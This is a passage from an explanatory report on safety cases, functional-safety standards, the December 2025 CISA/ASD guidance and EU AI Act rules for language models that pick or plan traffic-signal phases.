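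The assurance case also needs to include monitoring after approval, such as an alert when the longest wait on any approach exceeds a limit, because a bad 90-second signal plan runs 80 times in a two-hour morning peak.

The second design is much easier to defend today, but it gives up the main attraction of the first, a model that responds to traffic as it changes. A city could recover some of that responsiveness by letting the model choose among plans that engineers have already approved, since each plan can have its own evidence.

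### Keeping the case valid

A safety case applies to one version of a system at one site. After an update to a model that picks phases, the old version's failure-free record is only weak evidence that the new version is safe, so the contract should forbid unannounced updates. If both versions make the same choice in all of 3,000 representative recorded traffic states, the share of changed choices is probably below 0.1%. If some choices differ, engineers can review those cases individually. An update to a plan editor affects only new drafts, because approved plans keep running unchanged.

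Changes to the road, such as a new speed limit, crossing or stop line, require a new review of the assurance case. Someone has to be responsible for telling the signal engineers about such changes, including temporary ones made by a contractor over a weekend.

Engineers need to set the threshold for the fallback in advance. Suppose the junction returns to actuated control after two missing answers in a row. At the 4.9% loss rate that Hu and Wang measured in their bus experiment, this would happen about six times a day even if the losses were independent. A junction that switches back and forth so often is hard to monitor, so a better rule might keep actuated control for an hour after each switch. Engineers should also trigger the fallback from time to time, because a fallback that nobody has used for two years may no longer work.

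Incident reports need to identify the controller in charge during each event. Without that information, the count in Beijing's headline about AI signals and zero deaths at 100 junctions is weak evidence of the AI's safety. A useful log records the model's version, its input and request, the rule layer's response and the colours the lamps showed, all timed by the same clock. Cities should keep these logs for near-misses, fallbacks and rejected requests as well as crashes, and share serious reports with other cities that use the same model.

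### What functional-safety standards ask for

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly, such as a monitor that switches a junction's signals to flashing. In the United States, NEMA TS 2, an industry standard for signal controllers and cabinets, specifies such a monitor. The monitor must react when conflicting signals are powered at the same time for more than 450 milliseconds, and it must ignore overlaps shorter than 200 milliseconds, which could be electrical noise. It also checks that a yellow lasts at least about 2.7 seconds.

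The monitor requires a yellow of at least about 2.7 seconds on every road, however fast the traffic. It requires the same minimum time between conflicting greens, so it would accept a 3-second yellow with no all-red. A safety case therefore cannot cite the monitor as evidence that the yellow and all-red intervals suit the site.

EN 12675, the European standard on the functional safety of signal controllers, takes a similar approach. The controller must detect dangerous conditions, such as conflicting greens or a failed red lamp, and enter a safe failure mode. For some requirements, the standard offers several classes from which the road authority chooses. Both standards deal with what the lamps show and provide no way to judge whether the controller chose a sensible phase.

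IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function in frequent or continuous use, SIL 1 covers rates from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours down to one in a million hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4. The standard also prescribes methods for development and testing, because testing alone was not expected to demonstrate the higher levels.

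IEC 61508 separates the ordinary control system from the safety functions that protect against its errors. The control system may stay outside the strict development rules, but the safety case may not then claim that it fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A model that picks signal phases could be the ordinary control system, with the rule layer and monitor as the safety functions. Both would have to be independent of the model, so the design could not let the model edit the rule layer's settings. If the model made a dangerous request more than once a year, the rule layer would also be classed as in frequent use under the standard, which would limit its failures per hour.

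Putting the model inside the safety function would be much harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That advice was aimed at older techniques, but the usual requirements for a complete specification and predictable behaviour are also difficult for a language model to meet.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, covers AI and functional safety. It distinguishes AI that is part of a safety function, AI that helps engineers develop one, and AI outside the function that may still affect it indirectly. Its lowest usage level is for AI separated well enough that it cannot affect the safety function. A phase picker behind a rule layer is outside the safety function but probably not at the lowest level, because its choices determine how often the rule layer has to act. A plan editor that could write clearance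 times would help develop the safety function.

The report also sorts AI technologies by whether existing safety methods can verify them. A large language model would fall into the hardest class, or at best the middle one. The report contains no requirements that a city could put in a contract. A planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply them.

### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most direct official advice on language models in physical control systems. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency for infrastructure, and its Australian counterpart, ASD's ACSC, published it with contributions from the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers that run physical equipment.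 The agencies list systems that "automate the flow of vehicle traffic" among those that can harm people.

They advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because a model may invent a plausible but false answer and so mislead an operator. They do not define a safety decision, so it is unclear whether choosing a phase behind a rule layer counts as one.

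Functional-safety engineers could reasonably say that the model does not perform a safety function. The guidance uses "safety" to mean functional safety, and at this junction the rule layer and the monitor perform the safety functions. The model only decides who goes next, and all of its options are lawful. By the same reasoning, a conventional controller makes an ordinary control decision when it extends a green light by three seconds.

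But lawful choices that involve ambulances, blocked junctions or slow pedestrians can affect whether people get hurt. The most sensible reading is that these are safety decisions and a routine choice between two queues is not. A design that follows the advice would leave these cases to conventional functions, such as emergency-vehicle priority and a detector on the crossing, and let the model choose only when none of those functions is active. That would exclude several of the uses where researchers have reported the largest gains.

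CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. With a phase picker, a person would have to approve 103 phase choices an hour at a single junction. This is impractical, and the approvals would soon become automatic. The plan editor fits the advice far better because its recommendations can go through the agency's existing process for approving changes. According to the guidance, language models also typically sit in business networks, well above the local controllers where a phase picker would act.

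The rest of the advice would apply to either safety case. Operators should first check whether established technology already meets the need, which for signals means comparing the model with good actuated control. They should test in simple simulations, then with hardware in the loop, before any live use. They should also set thresholds for returning to conventional automation, keep their manual skills, and log the AI's actions under a separate identity. Contracts should require vendors to disclose signs that their AI can give improper advice. The agencies acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly concern office and business computing, so operators have few relevant standards to certify against.

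The guidance is not binding, and language models have improved a good deal since December 2025. Better models weaken the concern about invented answers, but not the concern about speed of escalation, which would apply to any automatic controller that nobody fully understands.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets legal requirements for "high-risk" systems, including AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret a safety component as one that directly protects people or property from physical harm, which excludes systems that only optimise efficiency or cost.

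The draft's list of high-risk examples includes an AI system intended "to monitor road traffic and to adjust traffic lights accordingly". This describes a model that chooses signal phases, although the test alone might seem to exclude a model that shortens queues. A platform that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes is outside the category.

A language model that picks phases is probably a safety component under the draft, even with a rule layer. A vendor could argue otherwise, since one factor in the draft is whether a backup system could prevent the harm, and a conflict monitor is such a system. This argument is weak because conflict monitors are standard equipment, so the Commission's example would cover almost nothing if having one were enough to exclude a controller. In another example, a traffic controller that communicates with road users, the dangers of a malfunction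 also include gridlock and obstructed ambulances, and a rule layer prevents neither.

It is less clear whether a plan editor is high-risk. An engineer's approval does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. The draft also treats a chain of linked AI components as one system, so a vendor could not avoid the category by separating the model that writes plans from an AI agent that sends them. A tool that only proposes plans to an engineer resembles the draft's examples of assistants for grid operators, which are outside the category. If the plans go to the signals automatically, as they appear to in Beijing's Chaoyang system, the tool is much closer to the traffic-light example.

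The system also counts as high-risk only if a member state has designated its user as a critical entity under a separate directive on resilience. The draft leaves out public bodies for which traffic management is not an essential part of their general activity, which might exclude many ordinary town councils. As the law firm McCann FitzGerald points out in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the same AI system is outside the category when a body without that designation uses it. Two neighbouring cities could therefore run identical models at identical junctions under different rules, although drivers would face the same risk in both.

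High-risk systems need risk management throughout their life, automatic logs, human oversight, tests of accuracy and robustness, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Research has so far produced little of this evidence. *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility* (Conti, Perinello and Salviati, 2026) scored 35 papers on language models and related AI in transport from 1 (not mentioned) to 5 (fully integrated). The average was 3.03 for defined accuracy measures, 1.57 for robustness against attack and 1.09 for realistic attack testing. One paper on traffic-light optimisation averaged 3 across the first two criteria, and the spread of its scores implies that it got 5 on one and 1 on the other.

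These scores are a rough guide, because only some of the papers concern signals and some of the eight criteria, such as watermarks on generated content, have little to do with traffic control. Conti and colleagues also left out logging, human oversight and monitoring after sale, because those duties arise in deployment. A paper can be good research without meeting these requirements, but a city could not build its safety case from such papers alone.

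The duties for systems in this category do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The Council gave final approval on 29 June, according to datenrecht.ch's *Digital Omnibus on AI auch im Rat verabschiedet* (2026), and the change took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Rules for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate will apply from 2 August 2028.

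According to McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use before December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, but public authorities must bring theirs into compliance by 2 August 2030. Public authorities run most traffic signals, so a designated authority that installed a phase-choosing model in 2027 could have until 2030 to comply. An earlier deadline might apply if replacing the underlying language model counted as a significant design change, so vendors and authorities would need to settle that question before the first update.

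The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), so the traffic-light example could still change. The technical standards that would give companies a presumption of compliance are late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and the rest are still in development.
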